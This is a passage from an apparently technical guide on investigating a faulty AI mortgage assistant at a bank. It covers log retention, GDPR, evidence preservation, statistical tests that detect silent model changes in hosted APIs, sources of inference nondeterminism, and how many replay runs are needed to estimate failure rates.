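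In a July motion for penalties, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and of continuing to delete chats after Wang's order. They also alleged that it had replaced about a tenth of the 20 million, partly because the originals were gone. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). According to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), the publishers were still waiting in early November for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide the copyright claims without a trial.

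The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI could search what it had kept. The company compresses older logs, and until engineers decompress them, only a few details, such as the date, are searchable. It told the court that searching the full set for particular content would require a new system. The news organisations say that an OpenAI witness later admitted under oath that the company already had search tools. Whoever is right, the bank should decide how it will search its archive before it needs to. In a compressed archive, finding one conversation by its date is much easier than finding every customer who received the same wrong answer.

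### What a provider's terms leave behind

Each provider sets its own retention periods, which can differ between its products. The table shows the terms OpenAI published in June 2025. In all but the last row, OpenAI may keep data longer if the law requires it.

| Product | How long OpenAI keeps conversations | What an investigator can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The transcript, if the user still has it |
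| ChatGPT Team | As each user chooses; up to 30 days for deleted or unsaved chats | The same, with different gaps for each employee |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As the customer's administrators choose; up to 30 days after deletion | Whatever the employer or university decided to keep |
| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; some features store content for longer if the business configures them to | After a month, usually only the business's own records |
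| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs the inputs or outputs | Only the business's own records, from the first minute |

Zero data retention is a contract option for businesses. A bank might choose it to avoid storing customers' financial data on another company's computers, and a court can't order the provider to preserve text that it never stored. But the bank must then keep all the records itself, and customers have no second copy to check against the bank's version of events.

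Access rules can restrict an investigation even when the conversations have been kept. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the chats it stored under the court order. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations with Claude, especially those that users have not reported, and these limits slowed its search for three bugs, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

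### European law pulls both ways

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 5 lets a company keep such data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so the bank has to name a purpose and justify how long it keeps the data. Handling complaints is a legitimate purpose, but keeping every chat forever in case it proves useful would be very hard to defend.

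Article 15, by contrast, gives the customer the right to a copy of the personal data the bank holds about her, normally within a month, though the bank can take two months longer over a complex request. That data should include her question and the assistant's reply about her eligibility. The system prompt and the general policy page are not about her, so she may receive the conversation without the material that explains it. The right also covers only data that still exists, so if the bank had properly deleted the chat before she asked, it could lawfully reply that it has nothing to send.

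The regulation lets a company refuse to erase data that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. Under Article 18, the customer can also require the bank to keep data that it no longer needs if she needs it for her own claim. But she has to know about this right and use it before the bank's deletion software runs.

### A complaint eight months later

Suppose the customer waited until January 2027 to complain about the underwriters turning her down, eight months after the conversation on 14 May. The provider would have deleted its ordinary logs by mid-June. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs of high-risk systems, if it had applied, would have run out in November. Whether anyone could still investigate would depend on how the bank had balanced privacy against the need to keep evidence.

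Many companies could adopt a short retention period with a hold, which suspends deletion once someone complains. This works for harm that people notice quickly. If the bank deleted chats after 30 days, a hold in January would be too late to save her conversation. But the bank could also trigger a hold from an event in its own systems, such as a rejected application, and preserve the applicant's recent chats. This would have saved her conversation, because the underwriters rejected her only two weeks after the assistant said yes. However, the bank would then keep more data about people in financial difficulty than about anyone else.

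Alternatively, the customer could keep the text while the bank keeps only a hash. A plain hash protects her less than it seems to. If her message followed a standard form and the only unknown was how many months of accounts she had, someone could hash all 120 possibilities for ten years of trading and see which one matched. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value $r$ to the message $m$ and storing

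$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

The bank gives her $r$ and the exact text in a file to download, and keeps neither. In January she could return the file for the bank to check. This would support an investigation of her own case, provided the hash covered the whole conversation so that she could not leave out an awkward question. The file would not help the bank find other customers who had received the same answer, and it would not help her if she had lost it.

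Redacted transcripts have nearly the opposite strengths. Even years later, the bank could use them to count how often the assistant said yes to applicants with too short a trading history. But a tool that strips out every number would remove "eighteen months", the fact her complaint depends on. If the tool replaced the figure with a category such as "under two years", the bank could still do the count, but an engineer would not have the exact input needed to rerun her case. To refund the other customers, the bank would need a separate list linking transcripts to names. As long as that list exists, the transcripts remain personal data.

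With dual approval, the bank keeps the full text but encrypts it so that no employee can read it alone. It can split the key $k$ into two random-looking parts, $a$ and $b$, such that

$$k = a \oplus b$$

where $\oplus$ compares the two parts bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Either part alone reveals nothing about the key. The complaints department could hold one and the privacy office the other. If each conversation has its own key, the two offices can open hers without exposing anyone else's, or agree on a wider search and record their reasons. This permits every kind of investigation for as long as the bank keeps the text, so it is the best of these options for a late complaint, provided the bank can justify keeping chats for eight months or more.

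Separate keys also help reconcile deletion with the append-only logs that auditors want. The bank can put only the encrypted text into the hash chain and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The chain remains intact, but nobody can read the conversation, as long as no copy of the key survives in a backup. Dual approval doesn't protect the text from a court, because a judge who can order a company to produce its logs can also order both offices to open them.

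Reports from users avoid much of the privacy problem, because the person who sends a conversation chooses to share it. If a report captures the assembled prompt and retrieved passages when the user submits it, it may contain everything needed to investigate that case. But people report what looks wrong, and in May this customer had no reason to report a clear yes from her bank. By January she could send only what she had saved herself.

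In all these designs, the bank can keep most of the non-personal evidence for years. Old policy pages, system prompts, search settings and software releases ordinarily contain nothing about customers, so the storage limit doesn't require the bank to delete them. If the customer had saved her conversation, an engineer could run her question through the search system as it stood on 14 May and see whether it returned the outdated rule. That would be weaker evidence than a record of what the search originally returned, but the bank could obtain it without having kept any customer's chat.

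## Preserving the evidence and checking whether the model has changed

Suppose the customer complains on 1 June, a few days after the underwriters turn her down. Her conversation is still in the bank's logs, but some of the evidence about how the assistant produced its reply is already gone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of AI evidence by how quickly they disappear, adapting an older digital forensics rule that investigators copy the most short-lived evidence first. The table follows their order and adds who could copy each kind in the mortgage case.

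| | Evidence | How it disappears | Who could copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations on the graphics chips | New work overwrites it during or just after a request | The provider, if it had set up recording beforehand |
| 2 | The assembled context window: everything the model received | It vanishes with the request unless someone logs it | The bank, through its logs |
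| 3 | Network and tool traffic in transit | It is gone on delivery | Whoever was capturing traffic at that moment |
| 4 | Host memory: the working state of the harness and the serving software | A restart erases it | The bank for the harness, the provider for the rest |
| 5 | Serving logs | The retention period ends | Each company for its own logs |
| 6 | Retrieval store | Staff add, remove and re-index documents | The bank |
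| 7 | Agent traces and memory | The agent keeps adding to its memory | The bank, if the harness records them |
| 8 | Weights and saved copies of the model | The provider deletes them | The provider |
| 9 | Training data and records of how the model was made | They seldom disappear | The original developer |

The longest-lasting evidence is usually the hardest for the injured party to get. Weights and training data may survive for years, but the provider holds them. The evidence in the first three rows is usually available only if someone was already recording it, although investigators can in principle copy host memory afterwards if the server has not restarted. By 1 June the customer has only her copy of the conversation.

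The ranking describes typical systems, so the bank should also work out when it could lose each piece of its own evidence. The table puts logs before the retrieval store, but the provider keeps logs for 30 days, so those from a conversation on 14 May last until 13 June. A contractor who hears about the complaint could replace the outdated policy page in the retrieval store within the hour, so the bank should copy the store first.

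### How a hasty rollback destroys evidence

Within an hour of learning of the complaint, an engineer might restore the previous system prompt, delete the old policy page, rebuild the search index and restart the servers. The assistant then gives correct answers. But the rebuilt index may rank passages differently from the one that served the customer, so nobody can run her question through the original search unless a backup exists. Because the engineer changed the prompt and the page together, nobody can tell from the improvement which one caused the wrong answer.

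The bank has to stop the assistant from misleading people while investigators work, so it can make the assistant refer all eligibility questions to staff, then copy everything before repairing anything. If an agent is still misbehaving when someone notices, an engineer should disconnect the affected server from the network but leave it running, because a shutdown would erase its memory.

A provider's update can also prevent outsiders from examining the model that failed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the hypothetical example of a financial adviser's AI assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator saves transcripts and the version names the system reported, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator can still describe the harmful replies but cannot examine the model that wrote them.

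### What to copy, and what to ask for

The bank has grey-box access, so it should start with the assembled prompt and the serving logs for the conversation. It should then copy the system prompt, the retrieval store, any tool-call records and the configuration. Investigators need the whole store, with its index and edit history, rather than just the outdated page, so they can see which other pages the search could have returned.

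As soon as an engineer copies a file, the bank should hash it and send the hash to an outside time-stamping service. It should lock the first copy away and let analysts work only on duplicates. It also needs a chain of custody, a written history of who held each piece of evidence and what they did with it. An entry might record that an engineer exported the retrieval store at 10:12 on 1 June and handed it at 10:40 to the complaints investigator, who recomputed the hash and signed for it. A matching hash can't show that the store was the same on 14 May, so the bank also needs the store's edit history.

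The provider, which has white-box access, should first save any runtime evidence it still has. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that it then hash and sign the weights and datasets, save copies of the model, and record where each component came from. The customer and the regulator, who have black-box access, can save only the conversation, the times and any version name they can see, so they should immediately ask the companies for more evidence.

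No standard procedure exists for such requests. The bank's letter to its provider should give the request's identifier and exact time, and ask the provider to:

- keep its logs of that request beyond 13 June;
- state which model version, number format and sampling settings handled the request, and whether it added any hidden instructions;
- list every change to these since 14 May;
- keep the weights, and say how long the bank can still send requests to that version.

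The provider may refuse, so it's better for the bank to put these duties in the contract before anything goes wrong.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". Nobody has tested it on a set of real investigations, and some steps, especially black-box preservation, depend on still-immature tools.

### Why a version name doesn't prove the model is unchanged

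The bank can't copy the hosted model, so it can only record the name the provider reported. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a provider could change behind that name to save money. The provider could run a smaller model at busy times, quantize the weights (store them as less precise numbers), shorten the context window, change a hidden prompt, limit the model's reasoning, or reuse a cached answer to a similar question. A user who sees only the replies would rarely notice if the provider made such changes for a small share of requests.

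Some changes are openly announced but easy to miss. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored a Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 endpoint, an address where a provider offers a model. On 29 January the hosting company, Together AI, redirected it to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, and recorded the switch in its public changelog. Other changes are accidental, like the Anthropic bugs mentioned earlier. At their peak, these affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so two customers using the same model name at the same time could have received replies of different quality.

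The risk is greater with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared the outputs of these resellers' "shadow APIs" with those of the official models. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both produced outputs that were statistically distinguishable from those of the real models.

### What version attestation would have to bind together

Investigators need a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this model version attestation. They see the EU's AI Act as pointing towards this need, but the Act doesn't define a mechanism for it.

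The simplest version is a signed receipt. *AEX* (2026) proposes one for existing APIs that binds a particular request to a particular response, so neither the bank nor the customer could later alter the exchange unnoticed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) binds more of the system by signing a single hash:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(h(\pi, \sigma_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{M}, y)\big)$$

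Here $\pi$ is the system prompt, $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ a signed commitment to the inputs, $\sigma_M$ an attestation of the model and $y$ the output.

Song objects that a provider's receipt comes from the party whose honesty is in question, which is also the problem with a log that the bank signs itself. A secure processor could sign a record of what it ran, but users would have to trust the chip maker, and only certain chips can do this.

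Song instead proposes a mathematical proof. The provider publishes a commitment that fixes its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. After each reply, background software proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation match the commitment. If half the pieces were wrong, one check would miss the problem half the time, but 20 independent checks would all miss it only about once in a million.

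The default settings still let a provider skip almost half of the computation in every reply. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. In Song's tests, one proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

In the mortgage case, the bank runs the search, so even a perfect proof from the provider would not settle the case. The bank would have to attest which passages its retrieval store returned, and the provider would have to attest which model processed them. Investigators could connect the two records if both contained a hash of the same assembled prompt.

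### Comparing two sets of replies

Without attestation, an outsider has to infer from the outputs whether the model has changed. An unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt, so one different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, here that nothing has changed, and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that probability, the p-value, is below a limit such as 5%, they reject the null hypothesis. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change.

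Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. One sample of replies comes from a trusted reference, such as weights that the developer has published, and the other from the API. The null hypothesis is that both sources give every possible reply $y$ to each test prompt $x$ with the same probability:

$$H_0: P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

Long replies seldom match exactly, so the test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character. It then compares the average agreement within each sample to the agreement between them:

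$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two API replies, but a reference reply and an API reply agree at only 9. Then $D = 12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$, whereas identical sources would give a value near zero. To find the p-value, an analyst can repeatedly pool the two samples, split them at random and recompute $D$. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least 6. If it is small, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

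The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, using 25 prompts and about ten replies per prompt from each source. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to its text. The test could rarely distinguish 32-bit from 16-bit weights. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's by about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

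A dishonest provider could detect users who send the same prompts ten times and answer those requests with the genuine model or from a cache. *Real Money, Fake Models* therefore warns against treating a pass as certification, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Ranking one reply among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder for the API provider to detect. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary user questions to the API only once, and generates 100 replies to each question from a trusted local copy of the model. The null hypothesis is that the API and the local copy give the same distribution of replies to every prompt.

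The test scores each reply by how unexpected its tokens are to the local model. It then finds the rank of the API's reply among the $m = 100$ local ones:

$$r = \frac{(\text{number of lower scores}) + U \times (\text{number of equal scores})}{m}$$

$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with about ten of the 100 API replies in the top tenth. If 40 landed there, the API would almost certainly be running something else.

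Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced anywhere from none to all of the replies, and scored their test by its average power over that range. A score near 1 means the test catches even rare substitutions. For hidden system prompts that removed a model's safety limits, the test scored 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for model equality testing. For 4-bit quantization, it scored 0.39 to 0.64. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it scored 0.05, no better than its 5% false alarm rate, and model equality testing did little better.

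Their comparison also shows that a harmless difference can easily set off a test. Model equality testing flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial because the provider left out the space at the start of each reply. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

A provider could still evade the rank test by replacing only a small share of replies. If it knew the method, it might also send the questions most likely to produce unusual ranks to the genuine model, a tactic Zhu and colleagues haven't tested. The bigger obstacle for the bank is that the test requires a trusted local copy of the model. If the provider has never published the weights, only the provider can run the test.

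### Tracking probabilities from a one-letter prompt

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the leading candidates for the next token. These numbers contain far more information than the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in return. Even with an unchanged model, the numbers fluctuate slightly, so the null hypothesis is that both sets of numbers come from the same distribution. The test averages each candidate token's log-probability over about ten requests at each of two times, and measures how far apart the averages are:

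$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens observed. Shuffling the two samples again gives the p-value.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some get extra training, as little as a single step. Others have random noise added to their weights, or have between about a thousandth and all of their weights removed. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open models, producing 290 variants, and scored each method by the probability that a changed model produces a larger difference than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

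| Method | TinyChange score (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Log-probability tracking clearly beats model equality testing on these small changes. Its lead over the algebra questions is less certain because the intervals overlap, but it costs about 2,400 times less.

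The researchers then checked 189 live endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. The researchers couldn't confirm the changes with the providers, because xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

A provider could recognise the one-letter prompt and give it a consistent answer, or refuse such short requests. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. It did not apply this minimum on its own API. Also, only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that the group reached returned log-probabilities.

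In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues removed that requirement by searching for prompts on which a model's two leading tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The test's null hypothesis is that the model's parameters are unchanged. It takes 50 baseline samples for each of five prompts, and each later check takes three more per prompt. The method scored 0.9 on an expanded version of TinyChange, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, it detected lasting changes on eight of 53 live endpoints, including the Together AI switch. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because users couldn't see the first token.

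### A test that starts after the incident needs an earlier baseline

All of these tests compare the model with a reference, which may be missing after an incident. If the bank takes its first sample on 1 June, it can detect later changes, but not whether the model changed between 14 May and 1 June. Published weights can serve as the reference for an open model, but for a closed model the bank needs samples from before the incident. It could have collected these cheaply when it approved the assistant for release and every day afterwards.

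Frequent checks need a strict threshold. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored hourly, therefore reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

If the bank has no deliberate baseline, its ordinary logs may provide one. The bank could take 100 complete prompts from 14 May and send each to today's model 20 times with the same settings. For each prompt, it would rank the old reply among the new ones by a simple measure, such as length. If nothing has changed, the old replies should be spread evenly through the rankings, for the same reason as in the rank-based test. At 8,000 tokens per prompt and \$3 per million tokens, the input would cost about \$48. Length could miss a change that matters, so an even spread would be weak evidence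 that the model is the same.

These tests can show that a model has changed, but not what the provider altered or whether the change affected answers about mortgages. Dating the change is still useful, because investigators can then tell whether the model they can question today came into use before or after the customer's conversation.

### When the provider retires the model

Eventually the provider may withdraw the model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and withdrew it on 5 August. If the bank's assistant had used that model, an investigator could have queried it after a complaint on 1 June, but not after one in January 2027. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates, so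 a model may remain available there after Anthropic withdraws it.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons, so a model that OpenAI withdraws because it caused harm might disappear fastest. A customer's fine-tuned version shuts down with its base model. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its reusable prompt objects and told developers to move the text into their own code. A business whose only copy of a system prompt is in one of these objects could lose it.

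A company can withdraw a model without deleting it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI's retirement policy contains no such promise, though it says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

Anthropic's commitment to store model weights doesn't give outside investigators any right to use them. The company does still offer one retired model, Claude Opus 3, to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API, after retiring it in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't commit to offering the same access to every future model. Even with the weights, investigators couldn't recreate the service that answered the customer without more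 information, because the serving software, number formats and any hidden instructions also affect the replies.

If the bank is notified that a model will be retired while a complaint is open, it should use the remaining weeks to send the customer's preserved prompt to that model several hundred times and save every reply with the version name returned with it.

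## Reproducing the failure

A replay runs a recorded case again, either unchanged or with one element altered. The bank does this when it sends the customer's preserved prompt to the model again. It first has to decide what would count as reproducing the failure, because different results support different claims. An engineer might get the reply the customer received, word for word, or a differently worded yes on the fortieth attempt.

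The strictest standard is an identical output. If the engineer runs the recorded inputs through the same system and gets exactly the reply the customer received, the record very probably contains everything that determined it, because a long reply is unlikely to match by accident. The engineer can then change one element, such as the policy page, and see whether the reply changes. But the match doesn't show how often other customers would get the same answer.

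Reproducing the same kind of failure is often enough. Here, that means any reply that tells an applicant with less than two years of accounts that she qualifies. One such reply refutes a claim that the assistant could never have given one. The bank should write down its definition of the failure before anyone reads the replies, because readers could otherwise disagree about whether "you may well be eligible" counts.

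The bank needs to reproduce the failure rate, the share of runs that go wrong, to estimate how many other customers the assistant misled or to check whether a repair works. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between bit-for-bit identical outputs, stable meaning and a stable distribution of outputs. It argues against making identical outputs the default goal, because rare dangerous replies appear only when testers sample many times. This is a strong objection to judging risk from one fixed reply per prompt. The paper still accepts that identical outputs are valuable for debugging and for some audits.

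### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

At a temperature of zero, the software makes no random draws, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. In practice it often doesn't, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives a different total:

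$$(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010$$

A language model adds up thousands of numbers to compute each score. A graphics chip splits these sums among its processing units, and the fastest way to split them depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When the batch contains one request, the chip gives half of the sum to each of two units and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, both units already have enough work, so one unit adds $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ in order. The customer's prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A calculation is batch-invariant if each request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch.

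The differences usually affect only the last digits of a score. But if "Yes" and "No" are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured the effect in four open models on Nvidia and Huawei chips. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably with the batch, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. A reply is therefore easier to reproduce when the model is nearly certain of each word.

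The same variation matters at higher temperatures. Software generates its "random" draws from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed produces the same draws. In the earlier example, "Yes" had a probability of about 0.665, so the software would choose "Yes" for any draw below that value. If a different batch lowered the probability to 0.660, a draw of 0.663 would produce "Possibly" instead, even if the engineer had restored the correct seed.

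### The Thinking Machines experiment

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies the changing batch size as the main cause of this variation. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing, in which some units may finish before others and so change the order of addition. But a typical language model uses no operation in which the finishing order matters, and a chip that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives identical results every time.

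Researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the standard kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on the chip, with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

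They measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. Some later accounts confuse this test with the one that produced 1,000 identical replies. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) attributes those replies to Qwen3-8B and reports a 61.5% loss of throughput, the amount of work done per second. In the original post, the larger model produced the identical replies, and 61.5% is the increase in time from 26 to 42 seconds, which means throughput fell by about 38%.

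### Making repeatable runs cheaper

Developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, soon reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% with two of the three attention methods it tested. In one set of 50 trials, SGLang produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Users can also attach a seed to each request, which makes runs repeatable at temperatures above zero.

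SGLang's deterministic mode slows down every request, although only a few, such as those for an audit, may need to be repeatable. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested a server handling 11 requests at once, one of which needed a repeatable answer. The deterministic mode reduced the server's output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. LLM-42 instead generates all tokens the usual, fast way, then recomputes the tokens for the repeatable request in fixed-size blocks, so that numbers are always added in the same order. If a token differs, the software keeps the recomputed one, discards everything after it and continues from there. With this method, the server produced 911 tokens per second. The prototype still delays other customers, because each check briefly pauses all requests.

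CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy requests. It processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels, but it was slower than them when the server was nearly idle, with one real request and more than 64 places to fill. It would therefore suit an investigator who runs hundreds of replays at once better than a bank with a few customers online at night.

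Engineers should test a deterministic mode on their own model before they rely on it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw token scores from SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, while varying the batch and how the software divided or reused calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four deterministic configurations tested produced mismatches in every test category. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the words unchanged, so these results don't mean that users would have seen different replies. The Vosti program itself matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and its developers proved much of its design mathematically. Even that guarantee holds only for one combination of hardware, software and number format.

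### Exact replay on a pinned system

An exact replay needs a pinned system, whose weights, software, settings and data are all fixed. Suppose that the bank had run an open model on its own servers in deterministic mode and had logged the seed. An engineer could then replay the conversation as follows:

1. Restore the same weights, serving software, number format and type of chip, and check the files against their hashes.
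2. Load the assembled prompt from the log instead of rebuilding it.
3. Set the recorded temperature, length limit and seed.
4. Supply the recorded result whenever the model calls a tool.
5. Compare the new reply with the old one token by token, and repeat the run to confirm that the result is stable.
6. Change one element, such as the retrieved policy page, and run it again.

If the replies don't match, the engineer should look at the first token that differs. A long identical stretch followed by a split between two almost equally likely tokens suggests a numerical difference. If the original token had a probability close to zero in the replay, a missing passage or a different model is more likely.

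The deterministic mode has to be on at the time of the failure. An engineer who switches it on afterwards can get the same reply every time, but it may not be the one the customer got, because nobody knows which batch her request was in.

Agents need extra care because they act on other systems. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, which uses a frozen environment or prepared responses. If the mortgage assistant had used its affordability calculator in May, a live rerun in June might use new interest rates, and the engineer couldn't tell whether the agent or the data had caused a different reply. A controlled replay removes that uncertainty, but a list of recorded responses isn't enough if the agent makes a new call. Returning the next response on the list would give the agent the result of a different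 call, so the engineer needs a rule for new calls, such as stopping the run and marking where it diverged.

If the assistant could also open applications and charge fees, the harness should send these calls to a simulated payment system so that a replay doesn't charge the customer again. The engineer also has to reset the simulated account before each run. Otherwise, the fee would already be paid when the second run starts, and the assistant might act differently.

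*Chronicle* (2026) describes a way to rerun chosen parts of a recorded run with new code while taking everything else from the record. The method reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times without calling a model. Because the model's replies came from the recording, these results show that the recording was complete enough to play back, but they don't measure how often the model would fail again. Rerunning chosen parts is more useful for testing a repair. In the same benchmark, tests that did this flagged every failure when a safeguard was missing and accepted the version that included it.

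### Statistical replay on a hosted model

The bank can't do an exact replay, because its provider controls the servers and its log records a temperature of 0.7 but no seed. Some providers accept a seed, but *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that they may promise only their best effort to reproduce an output, since the systems behind the service can change. The bank can still do a statistical replay, in which it sends the same case many times and measures how often the answer is wrong.

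The reproduction should keep the temperature at 0.7. Setting it to zero for cleaner results would make the model nearly always choose the most likely next token. If the assistant wrongly says yes in only 6% of runs at 0.7, 200 runs at zero might not produce a single wrong reply.

The bank should decide on the number of runs in advance and save every result, including errors and timeouts. When it compares two conditions, it should alternate between them. If it tested the old store on Monday and the corrected store on Tuesday, a change in server load or a hidden change to the model could cause a difference in the results. Graders shouldn't know which condition each reply came from.

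### How many runs are enough

If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model fails in 1% of runs, 299 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The table lists the runs needed at other failure rates and the input cost, assuming 8,000-token prompts at the earlier price of \$3 per million tokens.

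| Failure rate | Chance that 100 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.01% | 29 | \$0.70 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 | \$7.18 |
| 0.8% | 45% | 373 | \$8.95 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 | \$72 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 | \$719 |

One of the Anthropic bugs mentioned earlier initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. An auditor who sent that model 100 independent requests would have missed the bug almost half the time.

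The same formula gives an upper limit when no failure appears. With 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with $n$ clean runs is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 runs without a wrong answer, a failure rate of about 1% is still possible. If 100,000 customers asked a similar question, up to 1,000 could get a wrong answer.

These numbers apply to repeated runs of one prompt. If an auditor instead sends 300 different questions, each once, they are estimating the average failure rate across those questions, and that average can hide a group that always gets the wrong answer. If one in 200 questions comes from a self-employed applicant, a random sample of 300 questions has a 22% chance of including none from this group.

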